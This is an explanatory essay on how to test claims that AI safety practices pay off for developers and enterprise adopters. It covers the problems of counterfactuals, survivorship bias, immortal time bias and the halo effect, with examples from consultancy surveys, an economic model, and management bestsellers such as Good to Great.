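# How to judge claims that safety practices pay off for AI developers

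## What is claimed, and how to state it so that it can be tested

Safety practices are the things a firm does to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, or giving a committee the power to stop a launch. Two kinds of firm adopt them. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build AI models. Enterprise adopters use models that other firms built, as a bank does when it uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Consultancies call an enterprise adopter's whole set of safety and governance practices a responsible AI programme.

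Developers, consultancies and investors often say that these practices pay, meaning that firms which invest in safety also sell more, grow faster or fetch a higher valuation. Whether this is true matters to governments as well as firms. If safety pays, competition alone will push firms some way towards it, and a board can justify a testing budget on commercial grounds. If it doesn't, a government that relied on competition to make firms safer will have delayed acting without getting the improvement it expected.

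Most people who make the claim also have something to sell. They may still be right, but it helps to know this before looking at their numbers.

### Who says that safety pays

Among developers, the claim comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described the company in 2024 as betting that safety could be a winning strategy, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier worried that market incentives would undermine safety. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said "it's actually really good for business to be safe" in an interview at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) published in June. She reasoned that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk, and that none of them asks for a model that makes more things up.

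She then narrowed the claim herself, saying that safety and sales had been fully aligned "until pretty recently". Models now improve so quickly, she said, that "the tension is about time", because Anthropic needs longer to understand a new model's risks than its customers want to wait. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, her brother said more bluntly that Anthropic is under enormous commercial pressure and makes things harder for itself "because we have all this safety stuff we do". Anthropic gains more when buyers believe that safety and sales go together than when it admits that they conflict, so the admission deserves some weight, even though he added that he thinks Anthropic does more of this work than other companies.

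Consultancies address companies that adopt AI, and most of their claims include percentages. EY (2025) announced that companies with real-time monitoring of their AI were 34% more likely to see improved revenue growth. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* links spending of $25 million or more on responsible AI with larger profits from AI, and concludes that the spending is "not a tax on innovation". Accenture estimates that AI-related revenue grows by 18% on average when a company becomes fully mature in responsible AI. In PwC's *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) simulated hypothetical companies and found valuations up to 4% higher for the responsible ones. In PwC's *The AI trust dividend*, Bates and Henderson (2026) write that companies with trusted foundations get nearly double the AI-driven improvement of those with weaker ones.

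All four firms sell advice on governance. Bates and Henderson hold senior posts in PwC's trust business, and they print their statistics next to accounts of PwC's work for three unnamed clients, a utility, a bank and a chemicals company. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues report that when PwC surveyed American executives in 2024, the most common reason for forgoing responsible AI measures was that the executives couldn't quantify the benefit. A published percentage lets a seller answer that objection.

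The boldest claim comes from SAS, a maker of data-analysis software. *Trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI* (Gibson, 2026) reported the company's announcement, with research by the market-research firm IDC, that organisations applying trustworthy AI practices were 15 times more likely to report a strong return on their AI projects. In the previous edition of the research, presented in SAS's *Study*, such organisations were 60% more likely to double their return. The two editions measured different things, so the higher figure does not show that trustworthiness became vastly more profitable within a year.

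Investors make a similar-sounding but different claim, that a firm can make money by *selling* safety. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, runs a fund that backs companies selling safety tools. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he proposes to "make safety profitable" and names some of his holdings, including a company that certifies where an AI computation took place and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. The fund puts $100,000 into each company in return for future shares, according to Maginative's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, gives the larger example of Alice, a company that attacks models to find their weaknesses. Alice, whose customers include Anthropic and Google, raised $140 million in August 2026. But whatever Anthropic pays Alice is an expense for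 Anthropic. A booming trade in safety tools shows that somebody is buying them, but the question here is whether the buyers get their money back.

### The firm that nobody can observe

A claim that a safety practice, such as testing models, pays off for a firm compares how the firm did with how it would have done over the same years without the practice. Researchers call the second case the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so they look for a stand-in, usually other firms without the practice. The result is reliable only to the extent that the stand-in shows how the firm itself would have done.

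A stand-in often fails because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both the use of the practice and the outcome. In McKinsey's figure, the size of a firm's AI budget could be one. Few firms can spend $25 million on responsible AI. In PwC's simulation, a full programme cost 10% of a company's AI budget on top of compliance; at that rate, a firm spending $25 million would have an AI budget of $250 million. Such a firm has more data, more engineers and more places to use AI than a firm spending a tenth as much, and might well earn more from AI even if its responsible AI programme did nothing. McKinsey's measure partly addresses this, because it counted firms whose AI changed their earnings before interest and taxes by more than 5%, and a percentage does not rise merely because a firm is large. But a firm that has built AI deeply into its business would pass 5% more easily, and would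 also have more AI to govern.

### Five parts

The first step in checking a claim is to rewrite it so that it could turn out to be false. The rewritten claim needs to specify which practice leads to which outcome, for whom, over what period, and compared with what.

Take the headline of Gibson's article, that trustworthy practices boost companies' ROI in AI. (ROI is return on investment, what a project earns relative to what it costs.)

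| Part | The claim as SAS announced it | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | "Trustworthy AI practices", a bundle of governance, data quality and auditability | A team from outside the project tests every customer-facing AI system before release and can block it |
| Outcome | The organisation reports a strong or high return | Profit from those systems per dollar spent on them, with the cost of testing included |
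| For whom | Organisations in general | Retail banks with more than 1,000 employees |
| Period | None | The 24 months after testing begins |
| Compared with | "Laggards" in trustworthy AI | Similar banks that release the same kinds of system in the same months without such testing |

A testable version of the claim is that large retail banks that begin independent testing of every customer-facing AI system earn a higher return on those systems over the next 24 months, after testing costs, than similar banks that release comparable systems without independent testing.

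Filling in the table also shows that the SAS bundle includes data quality, which the slogan obscured. Clean data helps almost any AI project, safe or unsafe, so a manager could earn a large return on the whole bundle but nothing from buying the oversight alone.

The choice of outcome matters even more. The "15 times" figure compares the shares of organisations that described their own return as strong or high, 62% against 4%. Gibson also reports, from the same research, that organisations with the strongest practices did 1.85 times as well on gains across 13 business outcomes, including revenue growth and cost savings. Both figures are supposed to measure how much trustworthiness pays. Harm is also hard to measure. Roughly 8% of organisations told McKinsey that they had had an AI-related incident, while 99% of the companies in EY's survey reported financial losses from AI-related risks. The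 surveys asked different questions, and differences between the companies are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Unless a claim states the period over which the return is measured, readers can mistake an expected return for an actual one. South African organisations raised their score on the SAS trustworthiness index by 23.9 points in a single year, and 39% of them expect a strong or high return, which they may or may not get. Safety practices cost money from the first day, while any benefit comes later, so a study that stops after six months may capture only the costs. If a study has no stated period, researchers can stop it wherever the numbers look best.

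A firm considering one new practice, such as adding a testing team, is choosing between staying as it is and adding that practice. The gap between leaders and laggards in a ranking is weak evidence of how much difference the practice would make to that firm.

The "for whom" entry should also prevent the common mistake of applying findings about firms that use AI to firms that develop it. EY, McKinsey and SAS all gathered their figures from organisations that use AI in their business. Even if every figure were accurate, none would show that a developer grows faster by testing its models longer. Unlike the bank in the table, a developer sells the model itself, may have to hold back its main product, and competes with a handful of rivals for the same customers.

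### Less harm, more money

"It works" can mean that a practice reduced harm (a safety outcome) or that it earned the firm money (a commercial outcome), and either can happen without the other.

In 2026, Anthropic put safety ahead of sales with its Mythos-class model. The company judged that the model could help people wage cyberwarfare and declined to release it generally until the necessary patching was complete. Daniela Amodei told her Stanford audience that customers "all would love to use it" and that refusing them was uncomfortable. If the delay gave defenders time to repair their systems, it prevented harm, whether or not Anthropic later recovers the lost revenue through a better reputation.

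A company can even more easily profit from appearing safe without making its systems safer. In research by Accenture, 78% of companies believed that communicating their responsible AI efforts would significantly improve how people perceive their brand. But a company can publish a set of principles and win a contract because of them without changing its system. PwC's simulated companies gained value from a "trust halo" even in scenarios where no AI incident occurred, so part of their gain did not come from preventing one.

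Whether a practice makes anyone safer and whether it pays are separate questions. Each needs its own five-part statement and its own data, because safety can't be inferred from rising revenue, or a payoff from falling incident rates.

A related distinction concerns who receives the benefit. The private return is what the firm itself gains after costs. The social return adds the gains and losses of everybody else. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, offer a simple formula for how a firm values an AI investment:

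risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × spread of possible returns)

In an invented example, a firm with a risk aversion of 0.5 expects $10 million from an AI product, with a spread of $8 million. The product is worth 10 − (0.5 × 8) = $6 million to the firm. If testing costs $1 million and halves the spread by preventing costly failures, the value rises to 9 − (0.5 × 4) = $7 million, so a purely selfish firm would test.

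Suppose instead that the testing prevents $20 million of harm to strangers, such as people whom criminals defraud with the product's help, and that nobody can make the firm pay for that harm. The testing still costs $1 million, but the firm's own spread stays at $8 million, so the product is now worth 9 − 4 = $5 million to the firm. The selfish firm skips the test, and society forgoes a net gain of $19 million. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return in their formula is private and leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. They want insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors to bring more of that harm into the firm's calculation, but they don't claim that markets can solve the whole problem. Ralston, though enthusiastic, also concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some grave dangers, including existential threats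 from misaligned systems.

The private return can also be larger than the social one. If a reputation for safety only moves a customer from one developer to an equally safe rival, the rival could truthfully say that safety had paid, but the first developer's loss would roughly offset the rival's gain.

### How safety could pay, and how it could cost

The most commonly mentioned mechanism is trust among buyers. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) cites Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce. Johnston says that Salesforce's own customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. This is a concrete way for safety to increase revenue, and the account comes from a buyer, although one with a partnership to promote. But Kahn also writes that Claude wins enterprise customers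 largely because it outperforms its rivals at tasks they care about, especially coding. These explanations can both be true, and total revenue doesn't show how much each contributed.

When a company adopts an AI system, trust affects whether its employees follow the system's recommendations. SAS reported that 97.2% of users override an AI system's recommendations at least some of the time, most often because the system could not explain its decision. Better explanations might persuade employees to accept good advice, and the company would then get more from the system. But employees also protect the company when they override wrong recommendations. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking, and productivity figures would look similar in both cases for some time.

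The most direct saving comes from avoiding incidents, and insurance could turn that into a yearly saving through lower premiums. Tomei and colleagues cite commercial property owners who responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and then negotiated better rates. AI systems are opaque, which makes them harder for an insurer to inspect than a roof. Many firms also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from many of them at once. Insurers will find it hard to offer a similar discount for AI until they can tell safer systems from riskier ones.

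Safety might also speed up procurement and internal approval. Bates and Henderson say that organisations with high trust overcome the obstacles to using an AI system in weeks, while others take months or never overcome them. But an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses, is a cheaper substitute. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. An indemnity may reassure a nervous legal department about as well as a safer model would, without changing the model.

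There is less evidence on recruitment. Companies told Accenture that they expect responsible AI to improve their time-to-hire by 20%, and EY lists lower recruitment and retention costs among the benefits. A company could check the expected improvement in hiring speed against its own records within a year or so.

Safety practices can also hurt a developer's business. Testing delays releases, and customers can buy from a rival in the meantime. Safeguards also use computing power. Kahn describes how Anthropic runs separate AI models to screen users' prompts and monitor Claude's outputs, and somebody has to pay for that computation on top of the answer the customer wanted. The company also employs people to probe for weaknesses and investigate suspicious users. Refusing requests can drive customers away too. In mid-2026 Fortune reported a backlash, after which Anthropic said it would tell users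 when it was rejecting or downgrading their requests over national security concerns. Some of those users presumably had innocent purposes and could easily switch to a competitor. Kahn adds that Anthropic's stance on safety and regulation alienated senior officials in the Trump administration, a harm that no survey of enterprise adopters would detect.

A claim that safety pays is about the balance of all the costs and benefits. In PwC's 2025 survey, 58% of executives said that responsible AI improves return on investment and organisational efficiency. A year earlier, executives had told PwC that they couldn't quantify the benefits. They may have learned how in the meantime, but the 58% figure seems to reflect executives' impressions more than a calculation of costs and benefits.

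### A model of the incentives

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that, within limits, a developer would spend money on safety even if nobody ever blamed it for accidents its AI caused. In the model, business customers bear the cost of unsafe AI, so a developer can charge them more for a safer product.

Tsoy's example is a set of competing travel agencies that all buy access to one developer's model and use it as a chatbot. The chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the developer pays nothing. The game then has four moves:

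1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone maximises profit and looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the last move. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

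cost = *a* + *b* / (safety data)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β describes how quickly more data shrinks that penalty. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the penalty. The total includes both the developer's data and the agency's own, but the developer's data count for less because general training fits the agency's task less well.

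At the third move each agency adds safety data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target for the total:

target = (β*b*A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of the agency's own data and A is the sensitivity of the agency's profit to its costs. A heavier accident penalty raises the target and dearer data lowers it. If the developer has already supplied part of the total, the agency buys only the remainder. If the developer has supplied all of it, the agency buys nothing.

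At the second move, the developer and the agency bargain over the surplus that the agency gains from using the model. With better safety training, the agency pays for fewer accidents or does less training itself. This increases the surplus, and the developer gets a share of the increase through a higher fee, which gives it a reason to invest in safety training.

But the developer gets only a share of the benefit, while it pays the whole cost of the training. Imagine ten agencies, each of which would save $100,000 if the developer did more training, and a developer with the bargaining power to capture half of any surplus. Its fees would rise by a total of $500,000. If the extra training costs $700,000, the developer won't do it, although the agencies and the developer together would be $300,000 better off. The agencies would be willing to pool their money to pay for it, but they negotiate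 one at a time, so they never do. Tsoy therefore concludes that the developer may underinvest.

The agencies tend to aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies, β at 1 and services halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, each agency's target is about 53% above the profit-maximising level. The same target is about 3% below the level that would maximise market welfare, which also includes the benefit to consumers from the goods they buy. Tsoy's definition of market welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and a benchmark that did would presumably be higher.

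The algebra implies that a safety investment can earn the developer more money without reducing harm. As long as the agencies are still adding their own training to the developer's, each improvement the developer makes replaces training that the agencies would have done, so total safety stays at their target. The developer collects a higher fee and the agencies save on data, but travellers get bad legal advice as often as before.

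Tsoy's assumptions are reasonable for a first model, but the results depend heavily on several of them. There is only one developer, whereas a real travel agency can threaten to switch to another. The agencies are identical, and access to the AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business. Accidents become smoothly rarer as data accumulates, which is a suitable assumption for rude or unqualified answers, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. More safety training never makes the AI less useful, so the model leaves out the refused requests that annoy real customers. It also assumes that delaying a launch costs nothing.

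Another assumption of the model is that an agency knows how much a given amount of training will save in accident costs. Tomei and colleagues, however, describe large enterprise customers as unsure how to measure AI risk. This assumption seems to be the weakest part of the argument, because a buyer who can't tell a safer model from a riskier one has no reason to pay extra for it, and the developer then loses the incentive to make it safer. Trustworthy audits could help buyers tell the difference, which is one reason to care about audits even if only profit matters.

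Tsoy derives what profit-seeking firms would do if the model's assumptions held, which is not evidence that safety has raised any actual firm's profits. The derivation uses no company accounts, and nobody has measured the developer's bargaining power or the size of the accident penalty. In the model, extra safety lowers profits past a certain level, so it does not support the general claim that more safety means more profit. Tsoy also finds that a strict enough legal minimum could drive the developer out of the market.

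The model makes three predictions. Developers should invest more in safety when they charge a flat subscription than when they charge by the amount of text processed. Customers should cut back their own safety training when the developer does more. A safer AI model should command a higher fee. To test the third prediction, a researcher could look for two AI models of similar ability but different safety records and compare what business customers pay for each. If the prices were the same, the mechanism would not be operating in that market, even if the algebra were sound.

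## Find out which firms are missing from the sample

Any comparison of firms with and without a safety practice depends on which firms the researchers managed to include. Selection bias is the error that results when those firms differ systematically from the ones left out. Researchers sometimes cause it themselves by choosing firms because they succeeded. Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because failed firms are harder to find, since they no longer answer surveys and journalists stop writing about them.

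*Selection bias* (Farrell, 2003) uses the claim that taking risks makes firms successful to illustrate the first mistake. To test that claim, a researcher needs both successes and failures among risk-taking firms and among cautious ones. Someone who studies only successful risk-takers can't know whether many more risk-takers failed.

Readers are unlikely to account for the missing failures. *The Failure Gap* (2026), a post on Barry Ritholtz's investment blog, describes research on more than 30 areas of life, including restaurants and college degrees. Failure occurred about 61% of the time, but people's average estimate was about 41%.

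So a reader should ask for the sampling frame, the full list of firms from which the researchers drew their cases. The reader should also ask how many firms on that list had disappeared by the end of the study, and whether anyone counted the failed firms that had used the same practice.

### Why bold firms look better than they are

Denrell (2003) made the classic argument about missing failures in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers learn by watching other organisations, but they can watch only the survivors, after a large fraction of the original population has disappeared. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors.

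Suppose a risky practice has no effect on average performance but makes very good and very bad results more common. Firms with very bad results close or abandon the practice, while firms with very good results remain available to study. A cautious practice mostly produces middling results, so few of its users fail or become famous. An observer who sees only the survivors will find that the risky firms did better, even though the two practices were equally good on average across all the firms that tried them.

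Denrell thought of this at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article for Stanford's business school. The speaker had found that these entrepreneurs persisted after failures and won support from people who doubted them. Denrell realised that spectacular failures require the same qualities, because a person who gives up early and persuades nobody can't lose much money. Some "best practices" experts told Denrell that they hadn't studied failures because they were interested in success.

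The bias also favours firms that put all their resources in one place over firms that diversify, and Denrell argues that it makes unreliable, uninformed practices look superior to reliable, informed ones. Testing an AI model before release helps its developer learn what could go wrong, so testing could look worse among surviving developers than it really is.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. The sample starts with 500 cautious firms and 500 bold ones. Growth follows a bell curve with an average of 10% in both groups, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 percentage points for the cautious firms and 40 for the bold ones. Every firm whose growth falls below −10% disappears from the sample. That cut-off is two standard deviations below the average for cautious firms, but only half a standard deviation below it for bold ones.

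| | Cautious firms | Bold firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Average growth of all 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Number that disappear | about 11 | about 154 |
| Number that survive | about 489 | about 346 |
| Average growth of the survivors | 10.6% | 30.4% |

The last row comes from a standard formula for a bell curve with its lower end cut off:

survivors' average = overall average + standard deviation × (height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off / share of firms that survive)

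For the bold firms this is 10 + 40 × (0.352 / 0.691) = 30.4. For the cautious firms it is 10 + 10 × (0.054 / 0.977) = 10.6.

A researcher who surveyed only the survivors would conclude that boldness adds about 20 points of growth, when it adds nothing. The 154 missing bold firms shrank by about 36% on average, and including them brings the average for all 500 back to 10%. Boldness could look beneficial in the survey even if it were harmful. If the bold firms averaged zero growth, about 299 would survive, and those survivors would still average 25.8%.

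Choosing firms because they succeeded makes the problem worse. An author who looked only for firms that grew by more than 50% would find about 79 bold ones and almost certainly no cautious ones. The sample would leave out about 79 other bold firms that shrank by more than 30%.

The example shows that survivorship bias can make safety seem to pay less than it does. People who doubt that safety pays often suspect the opposite bias, which is also possible. Much safety work exists to prevent disasters, so a firm that does it should usually have a narrower range of outcomes, like the cautious firms above. If the careless firms that had disasters are missing from the sample, the careless firms that remain are the lucky ones, and the careful firms look slow by comparison.

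Luck can also mislead people about a single firm. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016), a review of research on luck in management, traces the Columbia space shuttle disaster to the habit of treating lucky near-misses as successes. A developer that skips a test and has no accident could easily make the same mistake.

Some safety practices are commercial gambles, though. A developer that holds back its best model while its rivals sell theirs may win the trust of the whole market or run out of money. If the developers that ran out of money are missing from the sample, holding back will look more profitable than it was. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the practice widens or narrows the spread of commercial outcomes.

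A long record of survival doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) argue that the average skill of survivors can eventually fall as selection continues. If luck is occasionally extreme, the few left after many rounds may have survived mostly through luck.

### A safety board that arrives late

Timing can produce the opposite error and make a useless practice seem to help firms survive. If 1,000 firms open and 10% of those remaining close each year for reasons unrelated to safety, about 590 are still open after five years. Half of those, 295 firms, then set up a safety board that has no effect. Five years later, 174 of the 295 are still open.

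A researcher now compares every firm that ever had a safety board with every firm that never did. Of the firms with a board, 59% lasted ten years, compared with 25% of the 705 firms without one, which include all 410 that closed early. The comparison is biased in favor of boards, which seem to more than double a firm's chance of survival, because a firm had to survive its first five years before it could set one up.

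The solution is to measure survival from year five for every firm. At that point, 295 firms without a board were also open, and 174 of them survived the next five years, the same number as in the group with a board.

Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. One analysis suggested that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers, but it credited the winners with the years they had lived before winning. A reanalysis without that mistake cut the advantage to about one year, which was no longer statistically significant.

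### How two bestsellers chose their companies

Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, consultants at McKinsey, published *In Search of Excellence* in 1982. They drew eight principles of good management from 43 American companies. In *Tom Peters's True Confessions*, written for the book's twentieth anniversary, Peters recalled that they had asked McKinsey partners and other well-connected people "Who's cool?" They got 62 names, then used financial measures to cut the list to 43.

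The anniversary article also contains the sentence "We faked the data", which people still quote against the book. In 2007 Peters, in *Fed Up. But … (My Own Fault.)*, disowned that sentence and put the original number of nominees at roughly 100. He conceded that changing the financial hurdle, for example by using a baseline of 20 years instead of 10, could significantly change which companies qualified. Whichever account is right, the consultants looked for admired companies and then kept the profitable ones. They had no group of unsuccessful companies to check for the same eight principles.

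Jim Collins's article *Good to Great*, which introduced his 2001 book of the same name, describes how a team searched 1,435 established companies and kept 11. Each had gone from ordinary results to stock returns at least three times those of the market over 15 years. Each also had to be a significant, independent company that was still on an upward trend when the team selected it. A company therefore had to survive to enter the sample, as in a well-known study of corporate sustainability.

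Collins paired each of the 11 with a similar company that could have made the same leap but didn't, which was an improvement on the earlier book. Starting from the outcome can work. Medical researchers often compare people who have a disease with people who don't, but this works only if the healthy group shows how common the suspected cause is in the population that the patients came from. Eleven hand-picked comparison companies can't show how many of the other 1,424 also had modest, determined leaders, or how many companies with such leaders went bankrupt.

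Most of the companies judged excellent soon did worse. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, found that in the five years after the study, only a third of the 43 companies outpaced the stock market, and 30 of the 35 with available profit figures became less profitable. Clayman (1987), in *In Search of Excellence: The Investor's Viewpoint*, followed 29 of the companies as investments over five years, and 18 underperformed. A portfolio of all 29 still beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 1% a year, so the minority that did well must have made up for the rest.

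Clayman also followed 39 companies that ranked at the bottom on the same financial ratios, and most of their ratios improved. A portfolio of these "unexcellent" companies beat the index by 12% a year from 1981 to 1985. Bad companies aren't a reliable investment, though. When *Excellence Revisited* (Clayman, 1994) repeated the exercise for 1988 to 1992, shares in the good companies did better than shares in the poor ones. But in both periods the good companies' ratios got worse while the poor companies' ratios improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens because extreme results usually owe something to luck, which tends not to last.

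The 11 companies in *Good to Great* fared little better. Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found that only one continued to show superior stock performance by Collins's own measure, according to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*. They also objected that Collins had used the data to choose the month each company's transformation began, which makes an impressive 15-year run easier to find. In a second test, quoted in Klein's *Good to Great: Neither Good nor Great* (2008), Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck found that the companies' long-term stock returns did not differ significantly from those of the average S&P 500 company.

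A later calculation was more favorable to both books. In McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?*, Chris Bradley tracked the companies from these books and a third, *Built to Last*, for 15 or 20 years after publication. When a company left the stock market, Bradley's team assumed that an investor put the proceeds into the index, so departed companies still counted. The combined portfolio beat the index by 1.7%, apparently per year. But 16 companies trailed the index by more than 5%, twice as many as beat it by that much. Without Wal-Mart, Intel and Philip Morris, the advantage almost disappeared. The portfolio's return is therefore a poor guide to what the manager of a single company could expect.

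A reader asked Klein whether the companies might have declined because they stopped following the principles. Klein replied that Collins had selected them for their financial performance and had not controlled for changes in leaders or practices either. The later decline suggests that the original success was weak evidence for the advice, though it doesn't prove that the advice was bad.

### How many winners chance produces

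Even a complete sample would contain firms that did well for years by luck. Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed estimated how many, and they explain their method in *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio* (Ivey Business Journal). They took more than 17,000 firms that traded on American exchanges between 1966 and 2006 and ranked them each year by return on assets (profit relative to what the firm owns), adjusting for industry, size and other factors. Then they divided the ranking into tenths and counted how often firms moved from one tenth to another.

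A firm in the top tenth had a 49% chance of being there again the next year. The researchers used chances like this one to simulate each firm's random moves between tenths over the number of years it appeared in the data. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for every firm. At these odds, about 58 of every 1,000 firms that start in the top tenth will stay there for five years in a row, counting the first (0.49⁴ ≈ 0.058), and could earn admiring press profiles for a streak produced by chance.

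The number of firms matters as much as the length of the streak. For a single firm with ten years of data, four years in the top tenth are enough to be 90% confident that its record isn't due to chance alone. But so many firms have ten years of data that more than half of those passing this test would be false positives. To bring the risk of a false positive below 10%, the researchers had to require ten top years out of ten.

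They then checked the companies that 11 popular studies had held up as successes. They could classify 150 of the 228 companies, and only 30 of those passed the strict test. *In Search of Excellence* had three passes out of 13, and *Good to Great* had none out of eight. This is a little unfair to *Good to Great*, which selected companies on stock returns, whereas the test uses return on assets. A company can also fail the test without being merely lucky. The loaded die probably already includes some real advantages, since good management may be one reason firms stay at the top. The researchers conclude only that nobody can confidently rule out luck.

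Some firms do seem to have a lasting advantage. Using data from 1965 to 2008, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, found more sustained high performers than their chance process would generate. But false positives were still common enough to fool many observers. Chance is hard to rule out for AI developers, because none has sold large language models for even ten years. A few years of exceptional growth can't show that a developer's safety practices, or any other habits, gave it a lasting advantage.

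### The missing AI firms

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. Eight months later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned from its consumer chatbot to business customers. A researcher who had followed all seven firms from the day of the promise would have Inflection in the sample. Someone who listed the leading developers today would probably leave it out, and would then find that every listed firm that had made the promise was still a major developer.

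What happened to Inflection doesn't show that testing hurts a firm. Four of the other six firms were already among the largest companies in the world and would presumably have survived with or without testing. All seven also made the same promise, so the sample provides no comparison with firms that didn't.

Most developers that leave the field don't go bankrupt. Argo AI, which built self-driving software, did close in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. But in 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI, though both start-ups continued to exist. A count of closures would miss these cases. An acquisition can also be a good result for investors. Procter & Gamble bought Gillette, one of the 11 companies in Collins's *Good to Great*, when it was performing well. Researchers need to decide how to classify such exits before they know which firms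 had strong safety practices.

A firm can also stay in business but drop the practice. Suppose a developer sets up an oversight committee, loses customers because the committee causes delays, and then abolishes it. A survey the following year will record a struggling firm without a committee, which will make committees look better even though this one hurt the firm. Researchers can avoid this error by classifying firms by what they did at the start of the study.

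Surveys of enterprise adopters usually sample organisations that are still operating and still using AI, so a company that gave up on its chatbot after a costly mistake may never receive the questionnaire. Many surveys also exclude small firms. EY's 2025 survey, for instance, covered only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Such companies have already succeeded, and they can easily afford safety work that might bankrupt a smaller one. A testing programme that costs $500,000 a year takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10% at a company with $5 million. A small company can therefore learn very little from even a perfect survey of large ones.

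Even if nobody can find the missing firms, a reader can work out how many it would take to overturn the result. Suppose that 100 surviving firms with a safety board grew by 20% on average, and 100 without one grew by 15%. Suppose also that every missing firm had a board and had shrunk by 40%. Ten missing firms would then be enough to lower the first group's average to 14.5%, below the second group's. Missing failures among firms without a board would push the result the other way, so a researcher has to look for missing firms in both groups. Researchers who studied workplace safety in Oregon addressed the problem more directly by measuring whether firms survived.

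## Check whether success coloured the safety rating

Even a complete sample of firms can mislead if the people who rated the firms' safety practices already knew which firms were doing well. Somebody has to judge whether a firm has a "strong safety culture", and people tend to judge successful firms generously. Safety ratings will then rise with revenue even if safety did nothing to increase it.

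Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or firm spills over into ratings of particular qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike identified it in 1920. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports his figures for 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of a cadet's intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Physique should reveal little about intelligence, so 0.51 looks too high. But good qualities may really go together in some people, and a correlation alone can't distinguish that from a halo effect. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the raters' general impression while keeping the thing they rate the same.

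### False news about performance

Barry Staw ran an experiment of this kind in 1975. Groups of students worked for 30 minutes on a financial puzzle. According to Jason Collins's *Assessing business performance*, they projected a company's sales and earnings. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well, and told the others that they had done badly. When he asked the students how their group had worked together, those told they had done well remembered a more cohesive group, with better communication and more openness to change. Rosenzweig notes that the groups had done about equally well.

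Many management studies had found that cohesive teams perform better, but the researchers had often asked team members about cohesion after the members knew their results. Staw concluded that studies done this way may show only that people describe successful teams as cohesive.

Staw's students had spent only half an hour with strangers, so the news about performance was almost the only thing they had to go on, whereas an executive has watched the same company for years. McElroy, Chacko and Downey (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, tested whether familiarity matters by repeating the experiment with new groups and with groups that had worked together for 12 weeks. The new groups reproduced Staw's result almost exactly, and the shared history gave less protection than the researchers had expected. McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*,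 adds that history affected how students described their own motivation but did not weaken the effect of the false news. Twelve weeks in a class is still much less than ten years in a company, but executives also have far more at stake in their company's results than the students had in a puzzle.

A halo can exaggerate a real link. In *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, Mullen and Copper combined the results of many studies and found a small but statistically significant link between cohesion and performance. The link was stronger when members rated their own group's cohesion than when experimenters had produced the cohesion. A halo could explain that difference, but so could success actually bringing members closer together.

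### Admired companies

Every year Fortune magazine rates large companies on nine qualities, including innovation, people management and social responsibility. Collins points out that Apple came first on all nine for many years. It seems more likely that people based all nine ratings on their general impression of Apple than that Apple was better than every other company at nine different things.

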